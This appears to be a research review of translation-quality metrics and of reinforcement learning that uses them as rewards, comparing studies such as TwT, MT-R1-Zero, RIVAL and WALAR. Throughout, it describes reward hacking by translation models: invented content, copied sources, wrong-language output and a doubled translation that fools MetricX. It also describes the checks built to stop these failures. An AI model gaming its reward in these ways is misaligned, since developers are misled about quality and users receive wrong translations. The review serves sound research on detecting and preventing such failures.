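|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| CometKiwi | 0.822 | 0.648 |
| XCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.678 |
| Average of the four other metrics | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.685 |

Across all comparisons, the correction made practically no difference. Among strong systems it gained 0.007, but this figure comes from at most 32 comparisons, covering three opponents and 11 language pairs. For individual translations by these strong systems, agreement with raters rose from 44.6% to 45.5%. The uncorrected COMET score did at least as well as each alternative metric, even though Tower's translations had been selected using COMET, so the usual advice to switch to a different metric would not have helped here.

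MintAdjust's accuracy rose to 0.866 when it used only reference-based metrics and was trained on all the other available systems. Much of the improvement came from the choice of metrics, since a simple average of the same metrics, calculated translation by translation, already reached 0.846. The researchers found this combination by trying several on their test data, so it may do less well in another year's competition.

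### Comparing candidates directly

A different approach is to compare translations with each other instead of scoring each one separately. The University of Amsterdam's entry, described in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026), does this with a language model. The model is given the source and two candidate translations, and it picks the better one or declares a tie. Because the order of the translations can influence such models, the model judges each pair twice, once in each order. A candidate gains a point for each win and loses one for each defeat, and the system outputs the candidate with the most points.

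The team tested this on human ratings from WMT 2025, using about 200 paragraphs each for English–Chinese and English–Russian. For each paragraph, they took eight translations at random from the competing systems and checked how closely each method's order matched the raters'. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, here as a percentage. The other columns show how often the method's first choice was also the raters' favourite, which would happen 12.5% of the time by chance:

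| Method | τ, Chinese | τ, Russian | Favourite chosen, Chinese | Favourite chosen, Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, pairwise | 22.4 | 30.6 | 20.2% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.4, pairwise | 20.8 | 30.8 | 19.7% | 36.0% |
| MetricX-24, largest version | 2.3 | 6.4 | 18.2% | 17.5% |
| CometKiwi, 2022 version | 1.6 | 2.2 | 15.2% | 11.0% |

The largest version of CometKiwi had the highest τ of any metric, at 5.2 for Chinese and 8.6 for Russian. Pairwise comparison therefore agreed with the raters much better, although it was only slightly better at finding the Chinese favourite. Low agreement among the Chinese raters may have limited how well any method could do.

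The test was probably harder for the metrics than ordinary selection would be. The eight translations came from different systems, some of which had been optimised for CometKiwi, MetricX or related metrics, and inflated scores for those systems would lower the metrics' agreement with raters. A developer who chooses among samples from one model does not face quite the same problem. The experiment also compared pairwise judgements by large language models with scores that much smaller metrics gave each translation separately, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the pairwise format and how much from model size.

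For their competition entry, Wu, Troshin and colleagues generated eight candidates with Gemini 3.5 Flash and eight with GPT-5.4, asking each model to improve on its previous attempt. Gemini 3.5 Flash then chose the winner, using 142 judgements per source text. In the test, its choice changed in 13.5% of Chinese pairs when the order was reversed, compared with 51.4% for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the test did not measure whether Gemini 3.5 Flash favours its own translations over GPT-5.4's, and such a preference could affect the final choice.

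WMT 2026, scheduled for 28–29 October in Budapest, also plans to have human raters compare competing translations side by side (WMT26, 2026). The organisers intend to have people rate every system except obvious failures, so automatic scores will no longer decide which systems are rated. To limit the cost, raters will see weaker systems less often as results come in. Zouhar and Kocmi (2026) present the competition's rating software in *Pearmut* and hope it will also make human evaluation more common in research. They reviewed 82 recent papers on translation models and found that 55 reported no human evaluation.

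## Language models trained with GRPO on BLEU and COMET rewards

Since 2025, several teams have used GRPO to train large language models on translation metrics. They borrowed the approach from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned mathematical reasoning through rewards for correct answers. Translation has no single correct answer, so these teams use a metric score as the reward. Many of their models write out reasoning before they translate. Learned metrics such as COMET agree with human raters better than BLEU does, yet two of these teams got their most balanced results by adding BLEU to the reward. One team reported that without BLEU, the model learned to raise its reward without translating better.

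### COMET rises while BLEU falls

In *Translation with Thought*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe TwT, a model that reasons briefly about easy sentences and at more length about hard ones. Before building it, they tried reinforcement learning alone on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. The training data were 20,000 sentence pairs, 2,000 from each of ten collections: German–English software texts, laws, medical texts, subtitles and the Koran; English–Chinese news, laws, subtitles and science; and Chinese–English web novels.

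An output earned one point for putting its reasoning and translation in the required format, plus a quality score between 0 and 1 for each metric in use. An output in the wrong format got −3. The team tried five quality rewards: BLEU, COMET, CometKiwi, BLEU plus COMET, and BLEU plus CometKiwi.

They report that when a learned metric was the only reward, its score was high while BLEU fell quickly. They call this reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing the task better. They say the model wrote vague paraphrases or copied words from the source instead of translating accurately.

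The evidence for this account is a training curve. The paper contains no examples of the paraphrases, no count of copied words and no human ratings of the models trained this way. But in the caption of the same curves, Ye and colleagues write that translation quality improved with every reward. Copying would have been easy to measure, since Chinese words in an English translation are in a different script. Ye and colleagues ran a language identification program on their models' reasoning, but they report no such check on these translations.

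A model trained with COMET as the reward is unlikely to copy whole sentences from the source, since the earlier version of COMET that Amrhein and Sennrich tested penalised untranslated sentences heavily. A single copied word would lower the score much less, and CometKiwi has no reference to check it against. Vague paraphrase is more plausible. If a metric barely penalises a wrong name, it may also barely penalise "the central bank" in place of a particular bank's name.

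But good paraphrasing also lowers BLEU. In two of the earlier experiments with BLEURT, BLEU fell by at least eight points, yet human raters did not find the translations worse overall. A fall in BLEU therefore shows that the wording has become less like the references, but human raters would have to judge whether the meaning has too.

### The same scores, explained as a difference in style

A study from the previous year gives figures for a very similar experiment. Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MT-R1-Zero*, trained the base versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 13,130 sentence pairs, half from English into Chinese and half the other way. They sampled eight outputs per source, used no KL penalty, and tried three rewards: BLEU, CometKiwi and the sum of the two. Each cell gives BLEU, then CometKiwi, then XCOMET on the test set:

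| Model and reward | Chinese–English | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, before | 14.26; 64.86; 76.76 | 15.90; 52.05; 67.13 |
| 3B, BLEU | 21.53; 66.33; 81.69 | 33.70; 60.58; 65.67 |
| 3B, CometKiwi | 18.41; 70.33; 85.98 | 24.32; 69.75; 76.92 |
| 3B, both | 22.54; 68.84; 84.08 | 36.27; 65.05; 72.10 |
| 7B, before | 18.23; 68.27; 84.99 | 31.14; 63.38; 69.83 |
| 7B, BLEU | 23.56; 65.35; 82.12 | 40.11; 64.57; 70.21 |
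| 7B, CometKiwi | 16.62; 71.66; 86.07 | 23.07; 72.07; 79.37 |
| 7B, both | 23.98; 70.81; 86.17 | 40.97; 69.43; 76.36 |

With CometKiwi as the reward, the larger model lost eight BLEU points on English-to-Chinese translation and gained almost nine points on CometKiwi. Ye and colleagues call this pattern reward hacking, but Feng and colleagues describe it as a difference in style. In their examples, the model trained on BLEU translates literally, the one trained on CometKiwi keeps the meaning but departs from the reference's wording, and the one trained on both falls in between.

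Neither team asked human raters to compare the rewards, so these scores could reflect either better translations or overoptimisation of the metrics. XCOMET rose by 9.5 points although it was not part of the reward, but it is closely related to CometKiwi and may share its biases, so the rise may not reflect better translations.

Training with the CometKiwi reward raised the smaller model's BLEU score from 15.90 to 24.32 for English–Chinese. The model initially translated poorly, and correcting ordinary errors also brings a translation closer to the reference. The two models began about 15 BLEU points apart and finished within 1.3 points of each other. Training on CometKiwi may lead models to translate in a similar way, with roughly the same overlap with the references, regardless of where they start.

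The reverse also happened when BLEU was the reward. In Chinese-to-English translation, the larger model's BLEU score rose by more than five points, while its CometKiwi and XCOMET scores both fell by almost three. If a fall in BLEU proved that a model was exploiting COMET, these results would equally prove that the larger model was exploiting BLEU.

Training on the combined reward produced higher BLEU scores than training on BLEU alone in all four comparisons. On English–Japanese, which was absent from the training data, the larger model scored 20.27 BLEU after training on both metrics and 14.94 after training on BLEU alone. Wieting and colleagues had seen a similar effect with SimiLe, and CometKiwi may have helped in the same way, by separating candidates that BLEU scores almost equally.

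Feng and colleagues report output lengths only for the CometKiwi reward, and these lengths include the reasoning as well as the translation. Their results therefore cannot show whether the BLEU reward made translations shorter, as BLEU+1 did in statistical systems. With the CometKiwi reward, responses first became shorter as the model learned the format, and later grew. Most of the improvement in CometKiwi came within the first 400 steps, before the responses grew. A KL penalty kept responses short without reducing the gain in CometKiwi. A model trained to translate without reasoning also did about as well as one that reasoned first, so the longer responses do not explain the higher scores.

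The reasoning became repetitive in both studies. In the trial by Ye and colleagues, three stock sentences made up about 73% of the reasoning for Chinese–English translations. The most common was a plan to identify the key phrases and then build a coherent English sentence. When Feng and colleagues trained Llama or Tower models instead of Qwen, the models often wrote placeholder text instead of reasoning. The format reward checks only that the reasoning is in the right place, and the metric scores only the translation, so neither rewards the model for writing anything more useful.

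### What adding BLEU does in GRPO

For TwT itself, Ye and colleagues used the reward

$$r=r_f+\text{BLEU}+\text{COMET}-\lambda\,r_{\text{rep}}$$

for every output in the right format. Here r_f is the format reward, and r_rep is the share of 20-token sequences in the reasoning that repeat earlier ones. The repetition penalty does not apply to the translation.

Adding two scores that both run from 0 to 1 looks like giving them equal weight, but GRPO compares each reward with the others in its group. Leaving aside the format and repetition terms, the advantage of output i is

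$$A_i=\frac{\sigma_B\,A_i^{B}+\sigma_C\,A_i^{C}}{\sigma_r}$$

where A^B and A^C are the advantages that BLEU and COMET would give on their own, σ_B and σ_C are the standard deviations of the two metrics within the group, and σ_r is that of their sum. The metric whose scores vary more among the samples therefore has more influence. This will often be BLEU, because rewording a sentence can change its BLEU score a great deal.

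An invented group of four outputs for one source shows the effect:

| Output | BLEU | COMET | Advantage, COMET alone | Advantage, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal and correct | 0.45 | 0.86 | −0.63 | +1.17 |
| Literal, one wrong digit | 0.40 | 0.85 | −1.26 | +0.71 |
| Good paraphrase | 0.20 | 0.89 | +1.26 | −0.52 |
| Vague paraphrase | 0.10 | 0.88 | +0.63 | −1.36 |

COMET alone would make the vague paraphrase more probable. The combined reward makes it less probable, but also makes the good paraphrase less probable and the translation with the wrong digit more probable. BLEU's scores vary nine times as much as COMET's in this group, so BLEU almost entirely determines the result.

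Actual training was less one-sided. When Feng and colleagues trained their larger model on both metrics, its CometKiwi gain was still about 70% of the gain from training on CometKiwi alone for English–Chinese, and 75% for Chinese–English. Many samples score better than others on both metrics, and in those cases the two metrics do not conflict.

BLEU is useful here because its weaknesses differ from COMET's. An untranslated Chinese word never matches an English reference, and a universal translation like the BLEURT hotel review matches very little of any reference. Combining the two metrics should therefore prevent crude failures. It protects much less against a wrong number or name in an otherwise literal translation, because both metrics penalise such errors lightly.

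### Results with the combined reward

TwT's training had two stages. The model first learned from about 7,000 translations with reasoning, which DeepSeek-R1 had written and GPT-4o had shortened or kept long depending on the difficulty of the sentence. GRPO with the combined reward followed, on the same 20,000 pairs as in the trial. The table compares the 7-billion-parameter version with its starting model and with the same model after ordinary training on 27,000 sentence pairs. Each cell gives BLEU, COMET and CometKiwi:

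| | Starting model | Ordinary training | TwT |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Chinese | 35.05; 85.44; 83.11 | 38.58; 86.34; 83.39 | 38.28; 87.27; 84.43 |
| Chinese–English | 12.63; 69.88; 70.22 | 15.77; 76.73; 75.37 | 17.93; 78.35; 77.30 |
| German–English | 28.82; 79.36; 80.53 | 35.72; 81.63; 81.11 | 35.53; 81.93; 81.90 |

TwT scored higher than its starting model on BLEU, COMET and CometKiwi in all three translation directions. Compared with ordinary training, its BLEU was about the same in two directions, and its COMET and CometKiwi scores were higher in all three. BLEU did not collapse, which is unsurprising because it was part of the reward.

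Ye and colleagues also tested the effect of removing parts of the method. On the domains used in training, their overall quality score, the average of BLEU, COMET and CometKiwi, fell from 64.77 to 64.52 without the repetition penalty, and to 64.18 when they also skipped the first stage. They kept both BLEU and COMET in the reward throughout, and no finished version of TwT was trained on COMET alone, so these tests do not show how much the BLEU reward contributed to the model's performance.

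They also varied the weight of the KL penalty from 0 to 0.05. BLEU stayed between 29.71 and 30.79, and COMET between 82.23 and 82.52. With no penalty, BLEU was 30.07, compared with 30.58 at their chosen setting, and the average response was less than half as long. The model therefore did not need the KL penalty to prevent a large fall in BLEU with this reward and this amount of training, but it might with a reward from COMET alone or over a much longer run.

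### What translators preferred

Three professional translators compared the 14-billion-parameter version of TwT with other models on 100 sentences between Chinese and English, 20 from each of five domains. They saw the source and two translations, and picked the better one or declared a tie. The automatic scores below are averages over eight domains, including German–English ones. The other columns show how often the translators preferred TwT or its opponent:

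| Model | BLEU | COMET | CometKiwi | TwT preferred | Opponent preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwT, 14B | 34.35 | 83.59 | 81.91 | | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.33 | 82.95 | 81.91 | 41% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.29 | 83.38 | 82.02 | 27.5% | 40.5% |
| TowerInstruct-13B | 31.72 | 81.90 | 79.26 | 54% | 30% |

TwT scores higher than DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 on BLEU and COMET, the two metrics in its reward, but the translators tended to prefer the DeepSeek models. On CometKiwi, which was not in the reward, TwT is level with one DeepSeek model and slightly behind the other. This pattern is consistent with metric bias.

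The comparison is loose, though. The preference for DeepSeek-R1 is small enough to be due to chance. The percentages for DeepSeek-V3 do not correspond to whole numbers out of 100 sentences or 300 judgements, so it is unclear how many judgements they represent. The paper also does not say whether the sentences came from the domains used in training. If they came from the other domains, the BLEU and COMET scores would match the translators' preference, since DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than TwT on both metrics there.

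TwT did clearly better than TowerInstruct-13B, a translation model of similar size, and the two DeepSeek models are far larger than either. The ratings are therefore good evidence that TwT is a competent translator for its size. They cannot show that training on COMET alone would have made it worse, because the translators rated only the version of TwT trained on the combined reward.

Ye and colleagues also had a language model sort the errors of eight systems into types loosely based on MQM. They report that TwT reduced style errors, which made up 26.4% of its total, compared with 29.6 to 31.0% for the other systems. But accuracy errors made up 55.0% of TwT's total, compared with 49.8 to 52.6% for the others. These percentages are shares of each system's own errors, so without the number of errors we can't tell whether TwT simply made fewer style errors or exchanged some of them for accuracy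 errors, as in the example of the seller with nothing in stock.

### Scoring words instead of sentences

All these rewards give one score to a whole translation, good parts and errors alike. Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, tried to avoid this by giving each word its own reward. XCOMET marks stretches of a translation as minor, major or critical errors, and a table converts each severity into a number. Training then maximises

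$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R_t\,\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)\Big]$$

where R_t is the reward for token t. Tokens that belong to the same word get the same reward.

Suppose each correct word gets a reward of 1 and each major error gets −5. If XCOMET marks only the year as a major error in "The bridge opened in 1968", the update lowers the probability of the wrong year without making the other four words less likely. A single score for the sentence would have moved the probabilities of all five words in the same direction.

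Ramos and colleagues tested word-level rewards on NLLB, a dedicated translation model with 1.3 billion parameters, and on two language models, Tower and Gemma, for translation between English and German. They also trained NLLB for English and French. They report that word-level rewards improved translations over their baselines in both automatic and human evaluation, and that the average reward rose steadily during training. The human evaluation makes this stronger evidence of real improvement than a rise in XCOMET alone.

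The method depends on XCOMET marking the right words as errors, which it did poorly at WMT 2025. If XCOMET fails to mark a wrong year, the year gets the reward for a correct word. Omissions are also a problem, because a missing clause leaves no word in the translation to mark. If every correct word earns a positive reward, a longer translation can earn a higher total reward. Ramos and colleagues say clipping helps reduce this bias towards longer translations.

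Training stopped once the reward levelled off. This works if the translations stop improving at about the same time, but it would have failed with BLEURT, whose score kept rising as the hotel review appeared in more of the translations.

### Rewards for document structure

Software manuals contain XML tags that mark headings, links and buttons, and a translation with a misplaced tag may not display properly. Ordinary translation metrics are not designed to detect this problem. Song, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues (2025) used rewards to fix it in *Structured Document Translation via Format Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on SAP software manuals in English, Japanese and Chinese, first by ordinary fine-tuning and then with GRPO.

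One of their rewards, TreeSim, treats a document as a tree of tags and counts the insertions, deletions and relabellings that would turn the translation's tree into the reference's:

$$\text{TreeSim}=1-\frac{\text{edits}}{\text{size of the larger tree}}$$

A document with 18 nodes, the median in the data, has a TreeSim score of 0.94 if one node is missing. TreeSim measures only structure, and a translation should have the same tags as its source, so an untranslated copy of the source would score close to 1.

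The other reward, Node-chrF, pairs the nodes of both documents in order and averages the chrF scores of the text inside them. A pair with different tags scores zero. The reward would penalise the untranslated copy, but it can also exaggerate a structural mistake. One extra tag near the beginning shifts all the later nodes, so correct sentences are paired with the wrong references.

The share of documents whose tags matched the reference exactly was 3.69 points higher than with fine-tuning alone, averaged over four translation directions. BLEU on the text without its tags rose by only 0.22. The model mostly improved at what its new rewards emphasised, which was also what the developers wanted. Song and colleagues evaluated the model with six metrics, all of them automatic. This matters little for the tags, because a program can check whether they match, but a gain of 0.22 BLEU is almost no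 evidence of whether readers would find the text better.

### Updating the reward model during training

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *RIVAL*, retrained the reward model as the translation model changed, whereas adding BLEU to the reward leaves the learned metric unchanged. The team, at the Chinese video site Bilibili, wanted to translate the casual speech in video subtitles between Chinese and English.

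They first trained a reward model to tell strong translations from weak ones. GPT-4o wrote the strong translations, and Qwen2.5-7B-Chat, the model they wanted to improve, wrote the weak ones. The reward model picked the strong translation 99.5% of the time. They then used it as the reward in GRPO.

The reward rose throughout, and the length of the translations looked normal, but the results were worse than those of ordinary training on the same source texts. Judgements by GPT-4o, which also served as a judge, did not show the same steady improvement. Some high-scoring translations contained things that nobody had said in the video. These additions are clearer evidence of overoptimisation than a fall in BLEU, because content that is not in the source is an error however well it is worded.

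The 99.5% accuracy was misleading because the reward model had learned to distinguish GPT-4o's output from that of one version of Qwen, perhaps partly by style, and training soon changed Qwen's style. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to this shift.

RIVAL therefore alternates between two steps. The translation model first translates a set of source texts, and the reward model learns to score these new translations below the strong ones. GRPO then trains the translation model on the updated reward. Li and colleagues write this as a game in which the two models pull in opposite directions:

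$$\min_{r}\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{strong}}[r(x,y)]$$

The reward model r is trained to widen the gap in reward between strong translations and the policy's current ones, and the policy π is trained to close it. If the policy starts adding invented sentences, they appear among the weak examples in the next round, and the reward model can learn to penalise them. Each round also includes some older translations so that the reward model continues to penalise earlier mistakes.

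This alone was unstable, so Li and colleagues gave the reward model a second output that learns to predict the BLEU score, with the strong translation as the reference. They did not use BLEU directly as a reward because a single reference can be wrong and many good translations differ from it. Once trained, the reward model needs only the source and the translation. Its prediction is less tied to the exact words of one reference than BLEU is, but the policy could also exploit this learned score.

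Li and colleagues report that RIVAL improved translations of the kind used in training without making the model worse on other kinds. They measured subtitle quality with CometKiwi and GPT-4o, and used human evaluation to check how consistent GPT-4o's scores were. But GPT-4o had also written the strong translations, so the training made the model resemble the judge. This could have raised the model's scores, because language models tend to score translations from their own family higher.

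RIVAL can update its reward model without new human ratings because it assumes that the strong translation is always better. This assumption is reasonable while the model is clearly weaker than GPT-4o. As the two become closer in quality, more pairs will have the wrong label, and the reward model will learn to penalise translations that a human rater would have preferred.

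## Rewards without a reference: copied sources and wrong languages

A quality estimation (QE) metric used as a reward has no correct translation to compare with the output. In studies from 2024 and 2026, models trained on QE scores learned to add invented content or answer in the wrong language, and some repeated the source instead of translating it.

### Invented rules for drinking whisky

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, used QE scores to train the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2 and the 1.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB. They used an algorithm called RAFT. The model samples eight translations of each source sentence, and ordinary training then makes the translation with the highest QE score more probable. The cycle repeats with new sentences. If a bad translation scores highest, the model learns from it as if it were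 correct.

One Chinese source was a heading that means "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:". COMET-QE gave the correct English translation a score of 2.84. It gave 5.60 to a version that added five invented rules, such as never drinking alone, and 4.58 to a translation into German.

Such outputs were rare at first, but they could surge late in training, because each round made them more probable. The reward kept rising while BLEURT fell in three of the four settings that He and colleagues tried with this version of COMET-QE. Their repair was to reject any candidate that was in the wrong language or whose length was outside an acceptable ratio to the source. Each cell gives COMET, then BLEURT, averaged over four translation directions:

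| Model and languages | Before | QE reward | QE reward with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, English with Chinese and German | 81.0; 67.6 | 82.8; 69.7 | 83.1; 70.3 |
| NLLB, English with Chinese and German | 76.5; 61.2 | 77.8; 61.7 | 78.2; 63.1 |
| Llama 2, Ukrainian with English and Czech | 74.3; 58.6 | 82.6; 69.6 | 82.6; 69.5 |
| NLLB, Ukrainian with English and Czech | 71.2; 59.4 | 73.6; 41.4 | 79.3; 65.9 |

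The checks prevented the collapse in the last row and made little difference in settings without a collapse. They also slowed the rise in reward, and in one setting the reward fell while BLEURT rose. He and colleagues report that human preference studies confirmed the improvements. They also acknowledge that the checks miss many hallucinations and that language identification programs are unreliable for languages with very little data.

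### What MetricX rewarded

In *Mending the Holes*, Liu and colleagues wanted to improve language models' translations for languages with few human translations. They used GRPO with MetricX-24, which scored each output from the source alone, and found several kinds of failure. In one example, the model had to translate an English sentence into Chinese. The sentence says that USA Gymnastics and the US Olympic Committee want to make sport as safe as possible. These outputs all received good scores:

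| Output | MetricX (0 is best, −25 worst) | XCOMET (100 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese translation, written twice | −2.91 | 89.97 |
| Korean translation | −2.36 | 97.90 |
| English paraphrase | −3.08 | 99.19 |
| Chinese translation with an added clause | −2.05 | 81.06 |

XCOMET scores cannot be negative, so the paraphrase's score must be 99.19, not −99.19. MetricX scored all four as if they had only two or three minor errors. Nothing in the source supports the added clause that athletes can now train without worrying about safety.

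In another example, the task was to translate a French sentence into German. MetricX gave −0.37 to a French paraphrase, −0.35 to an Italian translation and −0.29 to a German translation with added content. Since the scale ends at 0, even a perfect German translation could have scored less than 0.4 points higher than the outputs in the wrong language. That is a small incentive to translate correctly, and noise in the metric could easily reverse it.

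Such a reward encourages copying because a copy keeps all of the source's meaning, and MetricX-24 does not check the output's language. Liu and colleagues report that some models ended up repeating the source, and that a QE model gives such a copy a perfect score.

Writing the translation twice exploits the design of MetricX-24, which receives its input as one string of text with or without a reference. The model wrote a translation, then the words "Chinese translation", then the same translation again. Liu and colleagues think the metric treated the second copy as a reference, which the first copy matched perfectly. The translation was poor, since it turned USA Gymnastics into a general sports association. Only a small Qwen model with half a billion parameters repeated its translations this way, but it did so in every output.

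### A reward with two extra checks

Liu and colleagues then added two checks to the reward, in a method they call WALAR:

$$r=\begin{cases}-25 & \text{if the translation is in the wrong language}\\ \text{MetricX}(x,y)+20\,F_1(x,y') & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

One program identifies the language of the translation y. A second program finds passages in other languages and masks them, which leaves y′. Without this masking, a word copied from the source would match itself perfectly in the next step and earn a higher reward.

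That step pairs words of the source with words of the translation. A multilingual model turns each word into a vector, and two words form a pair if their vectors are similar enough. With a pairs, m source words and n translated words, the precision is a/n and the recall is a/m. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1=\frac{2a}{m+n}$$

Extra words raise n without adding pairs, and missing words reduce a, so both lower the score. An invented example with a source of ten words shows which failures each part blocks:

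| Output | MetricX | Words | Pairs | F1 | MetricX + 20 × F1 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct translation | −2.5 | 10 | 9 | 0.90 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| Added clause | −2.0 | 16 | 9 | 0.69 | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| Missing clause | −2.2 | 6 | 5 | 0.63 | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| Three words untranslated | −2.4 | 7 after masking | 6 | 0.71 | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Translation into the wrong language | −2.3 | 10 | 9 | 0.90 | 15.7 | −25 |
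| Copy of the source | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 20.0 | −25 |
| Wrong year | −2.4 | 10 | 9 | 0.90 | 15.6 | 15.6 |

MetricX alone would rank the correct translation last. Word alignment moves it above the outputs with added, missing or untranslated words, but would also reward the copied source and the translation into the wrong language. Only the language check blocks those two. Neither check catches the wrong year, because the aligner would probably pair it with the year in the source.

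A change of 0.1 in F1 affects the reward as much as two minor errors on MetricX's scale. The reward may therefore favour literal translations, since an idiomatic phrase often has no word-for-word equivalent.

The alignment score may also fail to stop a model from writing its translation twice. The published formula counts pairs, and the threshold for a pair is so low (0.001) that each source word could pair with both copies. A ten-word source and a twenty-word output would then have 20 pairs and an F1 of 1.33, although F1 should never exceed 1. The larger models did not produce this failure, so the main experiments do not test for it.

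The penalty of −25 also changes the advantages of the other outputs in a GRPO group. Suppose seven translations in the right language receive rewards from 10 to 16. In a group of only these seven, their advantages range from −1.5 to +1.5. If an eighth output receives −25, its advantage is −2.62 and the other seven range from +0.14 to +0.61, so even the worst of them becomes more probable. The alignment score therefore has its full effect only once wrong-language outputs have become rare.

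### What each check contributed

Liu and colleagues tested the parts of the reward on LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, a language model for about 100 languages. BLEU here counts pieces of words, and translations in the wrong language get the lowest XCOMET score. The last two columns give results for translation from seven languages, then into them:

| Reward | Wrong language | Tokens per translation | BLEU | XCOMET |
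|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.67% | 83.0 | 15.73; 18.81 | 65.73; 69.46 |
| MetricX | 92.43% | 40.0 | 1.47; 3.27 | 0.01; 0.13 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79.1 | 12.38; 13.71 | 70.84; 72.95 |
| Full reward | 4.44% | 65.2 | 18.11; 20.87 | 70.25; 72.43 |
| Human reference | 0% | 62.0 | | |

Training with MetricX alone turned an occasional fault into the usual output. The language check removed this failure, but BLEU was still three to five points lower than before training. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to added content. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the starting model's translations were even longer on average and had higher BLEU scores.

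Word alignment raised BLEU by six to seven points and brought the translations close to the references in length. Liu and colleagues write that the full reward was best on both metrics, but XCOMET was about half a point higher without word alignment. XCOMET may have scored those translations too high, since it is a learned metric like MetricX.

The weight of 20 is also a compromise. On validation data, a weight of 5 gave the best XCOMET score, 73.99, with 18.32 BLEU. A weight of 20 gave the best BLEU, 19.71, but an XCOMET score of 72.53, and both scores fell at 25. Liu and colleagues chose the weight by BLEU because training had optimised a learned metric. They also used BLEU to select translation directions for training, keeping those that scored between 1 and 20, so the design of the experiment needed references even though the reward did not.

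They tested the finished models on 1,414 translation directions, into and out of the same seven languages. For these tests, XCOMET and MetricX used references, and translations in the wrong language again got the lowest score:

| Model | BLEU | XCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before and after | 13.75; 14.25 | 54.06; 57.90 | −11.79; −10.42 |
| TranslateGemma-4B, before and after | 16.01; 16.97 | 63.16; 66.14 | −8.32; −6.75 |
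| LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, before and after | 17.27; 19.49 | 64.97; 71.34 | −7.42; −5.40 |
| NLLB, 1.3 billion parameters, no further training | 24.32 | 71.24 | −4.84 |

LLaMAX improved the most. Part of its gain comes from answering in the right language more often. About 3% of its outputs switched from the wrong language to the right one, which could account for roughly 2 of the 6.4 XCOMET points. Its average score from Gemini 3 Flash, which judged the translations using references, rose from 57.25 to 67.03. NLLB, a much smaller model designed for translation, still had far better BLEU scores than any of the three.

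Native speakers also compared LLaMAX's translations from before and after training, in a varying order that did not reveal which was which. For Azerbaijani–Portuguese, they preferred the trained model 42% of the time and the original 24%. For English–Kannada, the figures were 51% and 10%. These ratings support the full method, but they do not show how much each check contributed.

### Comparing the candidates in a group

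The checks in WALAR correct the scores of individual translations. In *GRRM*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead trained a reward model that takes all the candidate translations of a source together, writes a comparison, ranks them and scores each one. They found that language models judging translations one at a time often give several of them the same top score, which leaves GRPO with no difference to learn from.

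They trained the reward model on about 18,800 Chinese–English examples that Gemini 2.5 Pro had ranked, then used reinforcement learning to improve its rankings. The table gives the share of pairs that each method ordered correctly. The first column averages five sets of human ratings. The second is a test with idioms, slang and technical terms, in which the method had to prefer an expert's translation to a machine's:

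| Method | Human ratings | Difficult texts |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 39.1% | 44.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one at a time | 57.2% | 51.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole group | 66.4% | 88.9% |
| CometKiwi, largest version | 62.8% | 46.7% |
| Yang and colleagues' reward model | 62.5% | 73.9% |

Gemini did better on both tests when it read the group together. But the trained reward model was no better than CometKiwi on the human ratings, so its advantage comes entirely from the difficult texts. The measure also counts a tie as an error if the raters saw a difference, which penalises a judge that gives many equal scores.

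When Yang and colleagues used the new reward model in GRPO, BLEURT scores for translation from English into seven languages rose by an average of 7.5 points over ordinary training, and a language model's ratings rose by 16 points. They warn that reward models that output a score without reasoning can improve ordinary translations but are prone to reward hacking.

Comparing the candidates in a group could expose an invented clause if the others lack it, but it is less useful if they all share the error. A separate check does not solve this either. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so if all eight outputs are in the wrong language and each earns −25, none of them becomes less probable.

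### Reference-free training of an encoder-decoder model

NLLB, the model that collapsed in the experiment with Ukrainian, can also improve without references. It is an encoder-decoder model, in which one part of the network processes the source and another generates the translation. In *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026) applied GRPO to the versions of NLLB with 600 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They trained them to translate from English into 13 languages, using only about 1,000 English sentences. The reward was the average of CometKiwi and LaBSE, which compares the vectors of the source and the translation.

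LaBSE should discourage fluent translations with the wrong meaning, but it cannot discourage copying, because a copied source has the same vector as the source and so gets the maximum similarity of 1. The models still improved. chrF++ rose for all 13 languages at both model sizes, which rules out widespread copying, and the largest gain was about 5 points, for Traditional Chinese. The models may have avoided collapse partly because training changed only a small set of added weights and a KL penalty held the model close to its starting point.

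The clearest warning sign came from Yoruba, where the larger model's chrF++ score rose by only 0.12 and its COMET-22 score fell by 0.006. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues take this as a sign of reward hacking, but both changes are tiny, so the evidence is weak. Reward hacking would fit their finding that CometKiwi was worse than LaBSE at ranking Yoruba translations of known quality. In a small human study covering four languages, people noticed the large gains in automatic scores but not the small ones.

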